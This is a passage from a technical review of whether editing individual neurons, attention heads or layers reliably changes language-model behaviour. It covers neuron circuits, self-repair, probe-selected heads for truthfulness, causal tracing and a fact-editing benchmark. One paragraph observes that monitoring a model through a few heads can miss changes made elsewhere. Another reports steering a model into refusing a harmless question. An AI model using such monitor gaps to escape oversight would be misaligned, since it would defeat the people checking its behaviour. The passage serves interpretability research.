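In their second study, Arora and colleagues used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They looked for these steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier traced the same steps in another model using a learned dictionary.

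For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons whose estimated effect passed a threshold. The researchers then read automatically generated descriptions of what each neuron responds to and chose 23 neurons that seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups: neurons for capitals, for states, for Dallas and for Texas, neurons that lead the model to name a capital, and neurons that lead it to say "Austin".

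Multiplying a group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and the new answers fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. For the remaining group, six neurons for states, no multiplier tested changed the top answer, even though all six neurons had passed the threshold. Other neurons may have supplied the same information, or the estimates may have been too high. Testing this group alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

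Choosing 23 of the 257 neurons makes the circuit look simpler than it is. Some of the multipliers are also extreme, and multiplying a neuron by −4 takes it far outside its normal range. The neurons also respond to more than their labels suggest. Of the two "Dallas" neurons, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, while one of the "Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". Using the "Dallas" neurons to change what a model says about Dallas would probably also change what it says about Houston.

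The most encouraging result for component editing comes from a single neuron, number 8079 in layer 23. It had the highest estimated effect in the group that leads the model to name a capital, and its description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions in their dataset. In most cases they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

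This single neuron has the same effect on many questions, at multipliers much closer to normal than −4, so it is a good candidate for a reliable edit, at least on questions phrased this way. Confirming that would require testing the edit on text about other subjects and on sentences where the model should name a capital for some other reason.

### The Lion King neurons

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader case for neurons in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's argument that a neuron that seems to have several meanings has usually extended one meaning to related ones. For example, one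 neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. His concern matters for editing the "iy" neuron, because an edit meant for one of its three uses would affect all three, even if they have a common origin.

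Even if the audit is right, it mainly supports the second premise. Every neuron in a model could have a clear function, and the model could still use thousands of them for one behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes the essay's relevant evidence for the third premise, an experiment on a riddle about *The Lion King*. Qwen3-32B correctly answers "Scar". Removing 18 neurons related to the film lowers the probability of "Scar" to 0.24, and the model answers "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

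The comparison with random neurons shows that the choice of the 18 matters, but not whether the model needed all 18, whether a different group would have worked as well, or whether the effect extends to other questions. Yavuz adds that Goodfire did not report how it chose the number of neurons or which kind of ablation it used. His preprint examines these gaps in smaller models but does not test Goodfire's own neurons, because the 32-billion-parameter model was too large for the available hardware.

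### A group that passes the usual checks

Yavuz first tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. For each question, he selected 12 neurons from two layers. Six had the largest measured effects under zero ablation, and the other six had the largest estimated effects among the remaining neurons. He measured the margin, the correct answer's score minus the other answer's score.

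Setting all 12 neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing the selected neurons had similar effects when the questions were reworded, and it reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions. Most researchers would take this as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values on other capital questions, the median change in the margin was 1% or less. If the neurons had carried information about Paris, values from a question about another city should have made a difference. The values were nearly the same for every question. A neuron's typical magnitude was 2.53, and it typically differed from its own average on the other questions by only 0.12, so zeroing moved it about 20 times as far as changing the question did.

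| Replacement for the 12 neurons' values | Median reduction in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |

The model evidently relies on this constant signal, but the signal does not identify the city. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even when the two options were swapped. Silencing these neurons to change the answer about Paris would weaken the answers about the other capitals by similar amounts.

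Resampling is therefore worth adding to the comparison with random neurons, provided the replacement values come from a similar enough input. Values from a recipe might well have damaged the answers here, because the constant signal may be specific to quiz questions. Only the comparison with other capital questions separates the neurons' contribution to this format from their contribution to the answer "Paris".

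### All 4,096 subsets

For a closer parallel to the Lion King riddle, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions. "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" leads first to Simba and then to Scar. Each of the three models tested, which had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, could answer 10 or 11 of the questions, and the experiment used only those.

To patch the model, Yavuz ran it on a question about the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and copied the values of 12 selected neurons into the run on the full question. Yavuz copied them only at the last token of the prompt. A flip means that the patched model scored the intermediate answer, here "Simba", above the correct one.

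Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, so it was possible to test them all.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flips with the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flips with 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer, range over questions | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Smallest subset, median | 4 | 2 | 2 |
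| Questions with two separate subsets that each flip the answer | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. For eight combinations of model and question, a single neuron was enough. *do we need sparsity afterall*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that about five neurons in late layers are sometimes enough to flip a model's decision.

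These are the smallest subsets drawn from the 12 neurons that Yavuz had already picked for their effects on the same question. They indicate how few neurons an editor has to change, which may be far fewer than the model uses to work out the answer, because changing a close decision is easier than producing it.

In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the full group flipped the answer, patching either of two subsets with no neuron in common also flipped it. This suggests that neither subset can replace the other, because if one could preserve the correct answer on its own, patching the other would not have flipped it. An editor could target either subset in these cases.

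How often such pairs exist also depends on how close the decision was. Suppose each of 12 neurons reduces the margin by 0.5 and the effects add up. With a margin of 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the 12 contain two separate sets of five. With a margin of 4, it takes nine of the same neurons to flip the answer, so any two sufficient subsets must overlap. Yavuz found this pattern, with separate subsets in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 and in 4 of 13 with a larger one. He chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the arithmetic is a reason to expect the trend.

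The size of a sufficient group of neurons therefore reflects the model's confidence as much as the neurons themselves. A two-neuron edit that works on a low-confidence answer may fail on a high-confidence one. All three models here are small, and each could answer only about half of the 20 questions.

### Which questions the edit affects

A reliable edit should also work on other wordings of the target question and not change the answers to other questions. Subsets of the neurons that had large effects on the original wording also had large effects on other wordings, with rank correlations of 0.97 or 0.98 in the three models. The same neurons had much smaller effects on other two-step questions, even though each patch used the matching first-step question.

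| Median reduction in the margin | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons' own question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Other two-step questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |
| Own question, with values from an unrelated two-step question | 85% | 92% | 85% |

A reduction above 100% is a flip. This pattern is close to ideal for changing one fact, but changing two-step reasoning in general would require different neurons for each question. Li and Subramani similarly found that few neurons recurred from one example to the next within whole tasks. The neuron that flips capitals to states did work across most of its dataset, but all 50 of those questions are about the same kind of fact.

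In the last row, values from an unrelated question, which cannot contain "Simba", still removed most of the margin. Much of the patch's effect therefore comes from disturbing the correct answer, and the rest from supplying the intermediate one. The two answers' scores are consistent with this. Patching raised the intermediate answer's score by a median of 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7. Zeroing a group chosen for zeroing raised the intermediate answer's score by only 2.7 and lowered the correct answer's by 5.4.

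This difference matters if the editor cares what the model says instead. Asked about the birthplace of the Mona Lisa's painter, Qwen3-1.7B normally answers "Italy". After the patch, it began to talk about Leonardo da Vinci, as intended. After zeroing, it answered "France", which is neither the correct answer nor the intermediate one.

The website *Neuron Persona Library* describes an experiment that pushed each of a model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Probably, a hard enough push to many different neurons can disrupt the model's account of itself, since it seems unlikely that tens of thousands of neurons are all responsible for that account. If editing one neuron changes an answer, that is therefore weak evidence that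 the model normally uses the neuron to produce the answer, unless the edit keeps the neuron within its usual range.

### Compensation after an edit

Replacement can also work against an editor, when other components compensate for the one the editor silenced. Wang and colleagues discovered this in GPT-2 small in 2022, while studying how the model completes sentences with the right person's name. After they ablated the heads that normally copy the name, other heads that had contributed little before began to copy it instead. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found a similar response between whole layers and named it the Hydra effect. Researchers now usually call this kind of compensation self-repair.

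Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of the correct answer, and a later head adds 0.5. If ablating the first head makes the later one add 1.7, the score falls by 0.8 instead of 2, which is 60% less than intended. A researcher who ranked heads by the effect of ablating them would also underestimate the first head, and might never select it.

Backup heads differ from ordinary redundant heads, which do the same work all the time. A backup head may show almost no sign of its role in the unedited model, so looking for components that are active during the behaviour can miss it. The only sure way to find it is to make the edit and measure the other components again.

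Some self-repair happens without backup components. Normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, so removing one contribution makes the remaining ones relatively larger. Suppose a head adds 6 along the direction that favours the correct answer, other components add another 6, and the rest of the stream is perpendicular to this direction with a length of 5. The total length is 13, and the normalised signal is 12/13, or 0.92. Without the head, the length is 7.8 and the signal is 6/7.8, or 0.77. The head supplied half of the signal, but removing it reduces the normalised signal by only 17%.

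The effect depends on how much of the stream the signal makes up. If the perpendicular part has a length of 50 instead of 5, the loss is 49%, and normalisation hides almost nothing. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) identified changes in the final normalisation as one cause of self-repair, along with small sets of neurons that counteract the ablation. They found that the repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. The opposing neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found are another cause, because they oppose the signal less when it weakens.

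Most of this evidence concerns attention heads and whole layers. The subset experiment partly tests whether single neurons back each other up. If they did, changing two together would have a larger effect than the sum of changing each alone. Yavuz instead found that the neurons' joint effects were about a fifth smaller than the sum, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs departed noticeably from addition. But he chose neurons largely for their individual effects, and a neuron with a perfect backup has no individual effect. The near-zero completeness of the agreement circuits is better evidence against backups because it covers every MLP neuron, including those that seemed unimportant, though it comes from a single grammatical task.

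An editor can check for compensation by comparing the silenced component's direct contribution to the answer's score with how much the score fell. If the fall is much smaller than the contribution, something has compensated. Silencing the backup components as well may solve the problem, but a larger edit is more likely to cause side effects.

### Later layers pull activations back

Later layers may also weaken an edit in a more general way. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose that a model's layers pull disturbed activations back towards those that occur in normal text. This would explain why models usually keep writing coherently after someone adds a steering vector.

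Finlayson and colleagues took a residual-stream vector from real text, turned it gradually towards another direction while keeping its length fixed, and passed each version through the next few layers. If two versions that started a few degrees apart come out closer together than versions elsewhere on the circle, the layers are reducing the difference between them. This happened around natural activations in all the models tested, which came from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. The outputs changed fastest at about 90° from the starting point. The researchers call the stable region around a natural activation a basin, and they attribute the reduction mainly to the MLPs.

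Finlayson and colleagues also made artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as natural ones. Natural activations generally grow longer from layer to layer. The artificial ones often shrank at first, but after more layers their growth approached the natural rate. The researchers interpret this as the artificial activations moving into the region that natural ones occupy. The evidence is indirect, because two activations can grow at the same rate without being otherwise similar.

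A barrier usually separated two natural activations, and within it small differences in the input became large differences in the output. Steering would then work by moving an activation across a barrier. In one test, the researchers asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and pushed only the first token of its reply into the basin for refusals. The model refused to answer, and the following tokens stayed in that basin without further pushing.

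In a second test, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese, using either one strength for all tokens or a strength that placed each activation at the most stable point of the Chinese basin. On web text they had not used to set the strength, the model produced a Chinese token 74.8% of the time with the fixed strength and 77.9% with the variable one. The best possible strength for each token would have given 82.4%. The improvement is modest but consistent, and supports the view that the basins affect the model's output.

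If the same holds for component edits, an edit's effect need not be proportional to its size. A weak edit might leave the activation in its original basin, where later layers undo most of the change, while a slightly stronger one might move it across the barrier. Finlayson and colleagues tested steering vectors and artificial activations, but did not ablate neurons or heads. Editing a neuron also adds a vector to the residual stream, but usually a short one. A vector perpendicular to the stream and 5% of its length turns the stream by only about 3°.

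In the neuron experiments, changing a handful of neurons could flip an answer, which suggests that the layers are far from fully correcting changes of this kind. Yavuz also found that the effect on the Lion King question grew smoothly as he patched more neurons, without the sudden jump that a barrier would produce. Perhaps the layers tolerate small changes that resemble normal variation, such as a different answer to the same question, and correct only those that produce unusual activations. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of change at the same size.

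Correction presumably also depends on later layers working normally. He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, edited every layer of Qwen3-1.7B at once. They split each layer's update into a part parallel to the incoming stream, which changes only its length, and a perpendicular part, which changes its direction. Moderate scaling of the parallel part did fairly little harm, as expected, since normalisation removes most differences in length. But even small changes to the perpendicular part raised perplexity steeply. Editing many layers to overcome compensation may therefore also disrupt the correction that keeps the model coherent after a single-layer edit.

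## Whether the components where a property can be read are the ones to edit

The fourth premise of component editing is that the selection method finds the components that control the behaviour. One common method is to train a probe on each component and edit those with the most accurate probes.

### Inference-time intervention

The best-known example is *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), in which Li, Patel and colleagues introduced a method of the same name (ITI) meant to make LLaMA-7B more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers.

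1. Join each question to one of its answers, run the model on the result, and record the output of each of the 1,024 heads at the last token.
2. For each head, train a linear probe on four-fifths of these examples to distinguish true answers from false ones, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
3. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues kept 48.
4. For each of these heads, subtract its average output on false answers from its average output on true ones. Scale the difference to a length of 1 and call it θ.
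5. Measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ.
6. While the model writes an answer, add ασθ to the head's output at every token. The number α sets the strength, and Li and colleagues settled on 15.

The main score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment".

| Model | Without ITI | With ITI |
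|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 43.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 74.0% |

These were large gains in 2023, although putting example answers in the prompt worked better for LLaMA-7B, at 49.5%. The models are now old, but ITI's selection rule still matters because few steering methods choose individual heads (*LocUS*, 2026).

Li and colleagues also compared different edits in LLaMA-7B, each at its own best strength. Editing every head raised the score to only 35.4%, compared with 42.3% for the selected heads, which suggested that the selection was useful. The direction of the edit also mattered. When they replaced the mean difference with the probe's own weights, the score was only 34.8%, even though those weights are the direction learned in training as the best for telling true answers from false ones.

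### The best of 1,024 probes

Picking the most accurate of many probes makes some heads look informative by luck. Suppose that none of the 1,024 heads contained any information about truth, and that their probes' errors were independent. On 200 test items, each probe would have an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 3.5 percentage points

The highest of 1,024 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The best probe would therefore score about 61%, even though an uninformative head picked in advance would reach that score less than once in 1,000 tries.

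Luck cannot explain the 83.3% accuracy of the probe on LLaMA-7B's best head. Li and colleagues tested the probes on about 1,200 answers, so the best uninformative head would have scored about 55% if the answers were independent. Answers to the same question are not independent, but even if the test set were equivalent to only about 160 independent answers, that score would be about 63%. Luck is a bigger risk with smaller datasets and less accurate heads.

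Choosing the heads on one set of examples and measuring them again on another can expose those that scored well by luck, because their probe accuracy should fall back towards 50%. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* applied this check to ablation effects instead of probes. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two sets had a correlation of 0.974, so luck had little effect on them.

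Information about a property may also be spread over many heads. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) trained probes on 960 heads to predict the gap between a model's confidence in an answer and the answer's correctness. The best 48 heads (5%) accounted for only 15.8% of the total predictive signal, and it took 526 heads to reach 80%. The total ignores heads with negative scores, so it probably counts some noise as signal and overstates how widely the information is spread.

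Better probes can also change which heads an editor selects. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues, 2024) replaced ITI's linear probes with small neural networks in LLaMA-2-7B and averaged activations over several tokens. The new probes detected information about truthfulness in more heads than linear probes had. The edit raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions to 50.2%, compared with 36.4% for ITI. Without the improved probe, accuracy was 43.0%. The probe affects only the choice of heads in this method, so the 7-point difference is some evidence that choosing heads with a better probe improves the edit. But the full version also changed the model's predictions on ordinary text more, so part of the gain may come from a stronger edit.

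### Editing random heads instead

If probes find the right heads, editing those heads should work better than editing random ones. Wang and Veitch tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), using TruthfulQA and Alpaca-7B, which also has 1,024 heads. They applied ITI to the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and to 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the chosen heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

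This is weaker evidence for the chosen heads than it looks, because ITI uses the same activations to select the heads and to calculate the directions. If a head's output barely differs between true and false answers, the mean difference is mostly noise, and ITI adds a nearly random direction. In Li and colleagues' experiments, random directions raised the score only from 30.5% to 31.2%. Editing a random head might therefore fail because ITI adds a poor direction, even if a better one would work.

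To find out, Wang and Veitch trained an edit for each set of heads, using pairs of a truthful answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻ to the same question x. If π is a probability under the edited model and π₀ the same probability under the original, the training minimises the sum over all pairs of

[log(π(y⁺|x) ÷ π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) ÷ π₀(y⁻|x)) − 1/(2τ)]²

The first two terms measure how far the edit has shifted the model towards the truthful answer, and 1/(2τ) is the target for that shift. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, which multiplies the odds of the truthful answer over the false one by e⁵, or about 148. Overshooting the target also increases the penalty, which discourages larger changes than necessary. This objective, called IPO, is a standard one for training on preferences.

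The edit also had to stay within the selected heads. Let o be the outputs of a layer's 32 heads placed side by side, and W the matrix that maps them into the residual stream. A common form of lightweight fine-tuning, rank-1 LoRA, leaves W as it is and adds a small trained matrix baᵀ to it. The stream after the attention block then becomes

original stream + (a · o)b

The vector b is the direction of the edit, and a · o is its strength, which varies from token to token. But b is a direction in the stream and does not belong to any head. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced b with Wb, which splits into one part per head:

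original stream + (a · o)(W₁b₁ + W₂b₂ + … + W₃₂b₃₂)

Here Wₕ is the slice of W for head h, and bₕ is a list of 128 numbers that the edit adds to that head's output, much as ITI adds ασθ. Setting bₕ to zero for all unselected heads limits the edit to the selected ones.

| Edit | Heads | Effect on written answers |
|---|---|---|
| ITI | 16 with the best probes | Clear improvement |
| ITI | 16 random | Often no noticeable effect |
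| Optimised | All 1,024 | Nearly perfect balance of truthful and informative |
| Optimised | 16 with the best probes | About as good as all heads |
| Optimised | 16 random, same sets as above | Often as good as the chosen 16 |
| Optimised | 1 random | As good as all heads for 5 of the 24 tested |

Five of the 24 single heads were successful, and none of the five had high probe accuracy, so high probe accuracy is evidently not necessary. The other 19 did worse, so an editor can't use just any head. If the 24 are representative, heads like the successful five make up between 7% and 42% of the whole model's heads (95% confidence interval), or roughly 70 to 430 heads.

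Geometry may explain why editing a head with no special role in truthfulness can still make answers more truthful. Suppose some target direction in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream makes answers more truthful. A head can write only within a 128-dimensional subspace, but even a random subspace of that size typically contains a vector whose cosine similarity to the target direction is √(128 ÷ 4,096), or about 0.18. To move the stream one unit along the target direction, the head would have to add a vector about 5.7 units long, most of which would point in other directions.

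The unwanted part of a trained vector might do little harm. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured how strongly the outputs of four models respond to small changes in different directions. On a typical input, nearly all of the sensitivity was in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions out of thousands, depending on the model. Training could therefore find a vector whose unwanted part lies mostly in directions to which later layers barely respond.

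### What the optimised edit can show

A defender of probe-based selection could reply that a simple edit tests what a head already does, whereas an optimised edit adds new behaviour and so tests what the head can do after training.

The first half of this reply is right. Wang and Veitch trained on 6,560 pairs of answers, and even a single-head edit had 4,224 adjustable numbers, 128 in b and 4,096 in a. In their formula, only b is restricted to the edited head, so a can use the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit to a random head can therefore adjust its strength using information from another head in the layer whose probe is accurate.

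The second half is weaker because ITI also injects something. If a head's values for true and false answers follow two bell curves with the same spread, a probe accuracy of 83.3% puts their averages about 1.4σ apart. ITI moves the head's value by 15σ, more than ten times that distance, which puts it far outside its usual range. To test what the head already does, one could patch in its output on a true answer, or ablate it and check whether the model becomes less truthful.

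*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) avoids one of these problems by training a constant vector for each selected head, so the strength of the edit cannot depend on other heads. It compares three ways of choosing which 3% of heads to edit: at random, by probe accuracy, or by first training scaling factors for every head and keeping the heads with the largest factors. The table gives accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions.

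| Model | Unedited | ITI | Trained edit: random heads | Trained edit: best probes | Trained edit: largest scaling factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5% | 29.7% | 55.2% | 56.7% | 60.5% |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4% | 33.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1% | 32.7% | 54.3% | 56.5% | 56.7% |

Editing the heads with the best probes worked better than editing random heads in all three models, by 1.5, 10.5 and 2.2 percentage points. But training the vectors mattered more than choosing the heads, since editing even random heads raised scores by 18 to 25 points over the unedited model. On a test of reasoning about family relationships, random heads did better than the heads with the best probes in all three models, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. So probe accuracy can help choose heads, but the benefit depends on the model and the task.

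Wang and Veitch's chosen heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions after optimisation, though it was smaller than with ITI. These questions test whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones. An edit could raise a true answer's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, enough to put it first, and the model would still write something else. Since the probes also learned from fixed answers, it makes sense that they predict changes in how the model ranks such answers better than changes in what it writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special in changing what the model "knows", but they do not consider the result rigorous evidence.

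Training a steering vector does not always produce the wanted behaviour. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model (3 million parameters) to combine six numbers into a target number, backtracking at dead ends. By the end of an attempt, probes could predict quite accurately whether the answer would be correct (an AUROC of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet steering with the probes' directions did not reliably help, whether the researchers edited selected heads or random ones. Even vectors trained to make correct answers more likely fixed only five of 256 answers in the best case, and spoiled three others.

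A constant vector can plausibly make a model more cautious about common myths, which would improve many TruthfulQA answers at once, but it can't supply the sequence of sums that solves a puzzle. Editing random heads may therefore work well for truthfulness partly because truthfulness is easy to inject, and it might work less well for behaviours that require more computation. However, results from the tiny model are weak evidence about large ones.

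### Tracing a fact and editing it

The same mismatch appears with facts and whole MLP layers, even when researchers use an intervention instead of a probe to find the right place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and 652 facts that it could complete correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing. For example, a model might complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one point in the model and measures the recovery:

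tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) ÷ (original probability − noisy probability)

If restoring some layers raises the probability to 0.5, the tracing effect for those layers is 54%. Hase and colleagues restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time.

They then edited each fact with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They repeated this at nine layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If tracing finds the best place to edit, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects.

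| Information used to predict an edit's success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer the researchers edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect for that fact at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, larger tracing effects went with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the two were almost unrelated.

One weakness of these figures is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the result held with three other editing methods and with other goals, including erasing a fact, which is closer to silencing a component than inserting a false answer is. Across all these combinations, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage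 points.

Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's name, a task that closely resembles tracing itself. Even then, it helped by only about 3 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where a model carries a fact is a different problem from finding where best to change it. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered at other layers.

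Their edits changed weights in whole layers, so the numbers don't apply to single neurons or heads. But tracing is a causal test, so their result challenges the fourth premise more strongly than a failed probe would.

### Reading, using and injecting a property

A property can be read from a component if a probe can predict it from the component's activity. The model uses the component for that property if the natural differences in its activity affect the output. An editor can inject the property through a component if setting the component's activity to some value, natural or not, makes the model behave as if the property were present.

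In this small example, the components from which a statement's truth can be read differ from those that affect the model's answer. Components A and C are 1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, while B is always 0. The model's score for answering "true" is 2B + 2C, and nothing depends on A. The last two columns show what happens to the score on a true statement.

| Component | Probe accuracy | Patch from a false statement | Set to 3 |
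|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 0 | +6 |
| C | 100% | −4 | +4 |

A probe can't distinguish A, which the model ignores, from C, which the model uses. Setting a component to 3 can't distinguish C from B, which normally contains no information about truth. Only the patch with a natural value singles out C. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the property is located in the edited component, or that this is the only place it is located, as Yavuz's separate groups of neurons also illustrate.

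Some components in real models resemble component A. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real and invented things, such as the capital of a country that doesn't exist. A probe on one attention head perfectly separated the 50 invented cases from the 50 real ones, but the model still often made up an answer. Silencing the 500 neurons in one layer that best distinguished the two groups changed nothing, and steering along the mean difference between the two groups made the model refuse less often.

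This is a small preprint from a company, and the invented names were mostly obvious. It also reports one direction that worked for both reading and editing. The direction indicated whether the model would wrap its output in code formatting, and adding it to the stream removed the formatting every time.

A probe can help find features to edit, but it may not show which ones matter most. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) used an SAE to compare the features that a truth probe relies on with those that affect the answers of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The two sets overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features in both sets changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.

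A probe can also miss components that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions affected the count even though probes could barely read it there. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from the same positions, but changing those activations no longer affected the model's count. In a language model, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a non-linear probe could detect one kind of information at layer 1, while the model's own output matrix could not read it until layer 19 of 26. Editing the earliest layer where the probe works might therefore be 18 layers too early.

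Two studies of models that process images have conflicting results on whether random heads can replace selected ones. *Gaze Heads* (2026) forced 100 selected heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a particular panel of a comic strip, and the model described that panel. The same edit to other heads succeeded only 4–15% of the time, below the one in six expected from guessing. But *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) reports that none of its selected sets steered better than random heads from the same layers, and that the gaze-head setting had no effect on comics. The selected sets did differ in how much removing them reduced the model's performance.

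An editor who wants to make a model's answers more truthful may only need to find any place where an edit works and measure the result. But removing a property, or monitoring the model by watching a few heads, requires finding the components that the model actually uses. Monitoring is especially vulnerable, because a change elsewhere in the model could alter its truthfulness without changing the heads being watched.

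Shafran and Geva restricted linear probes to directions that strongly affect the model's output. Across four models, this improved median steering performance by 17% to 118% and reduced accuracy at detecting concepts by only 3%. A direction can therefore be almost as good as an ordinary probe's for reading a property and much better for changing it, but training for accuracy alone does not favour such directions.

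## Changing one behaviour and leaving the others alone

An edit to the right component can still change more than the editor wants. The fifth premise of component editing is that an edit changes its target and leaves other behaviours as they were. Testing this requires measuring both the target and the other behaviours. Facts are convenient test cases because a question about a fact has a definite answer before and after the edit.

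### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from items that each have several attributes. A city, for example, has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The other types of item are Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

Suppose an editor wants Llama 2-7B to place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The editor runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo and records the residual stream at the last token of the city's name. Then the editor runs the model on a question about Paris and patches part of the recorded vector into the residual stream at the last token of "Paris". If that part encodes only the country, the model should answer "Japan" when asked about the country and "French" when asked about the language.

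Repeating this with many pairs of cities gives two scores:

cause score = share of country questions to which the model gives the second city's country

isolation score = share of questions about other attributes to which the model still gives the first city's value, averaged over those attributes

The benchmark ranks methods by the average of their cause and isolation scores. An edit with a cause score of 0.80 and an isolation score of 0.60 averages 0.70, so it ranks below an edit with scores of 0.60 and 0.95, which averages 0.775. The second edit fails to change the city twice as often as the first, but it spoils only one-eighth as many of the other answers.

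Which edit is better depends on what people ask the model. If a share p of their questions concern the country, the two edits give the wanted answer at these rates:

first edit: 0.80p + 0.60(1 − p)

second edit: 0.60p + 0.95(1 − p)

The first edit has the higher rate only when p, the share of questions that concern the country, is above 0.64. If one question in ten concerns the country, the first edit's rate is 62% and the second's is 91.5%.

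The average also gives a score of about 0.5 to an edit that does nothing, because such an edit has a cause score of about 0 and an isolation score of about 1. That makes 0.5 a better baseline than zero for judging the results below.

### Coordinates, dictionaries and learned subspaces

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which part of the vector to patch. One method patches some of the stream's 4,096 coordinates, selected by a mask that has one adjustable number per coordinate and is trained on examples of the answers the edit should produce. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the directions along which the vectors vary most, and an SAE uses 16,384 learned features. For both, a linear classifier picked the components or features that best predicted the attribute. Another method patches the subspace that a linear probe relies on, and DAS learns a subspace directly from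 the effects of patching it.

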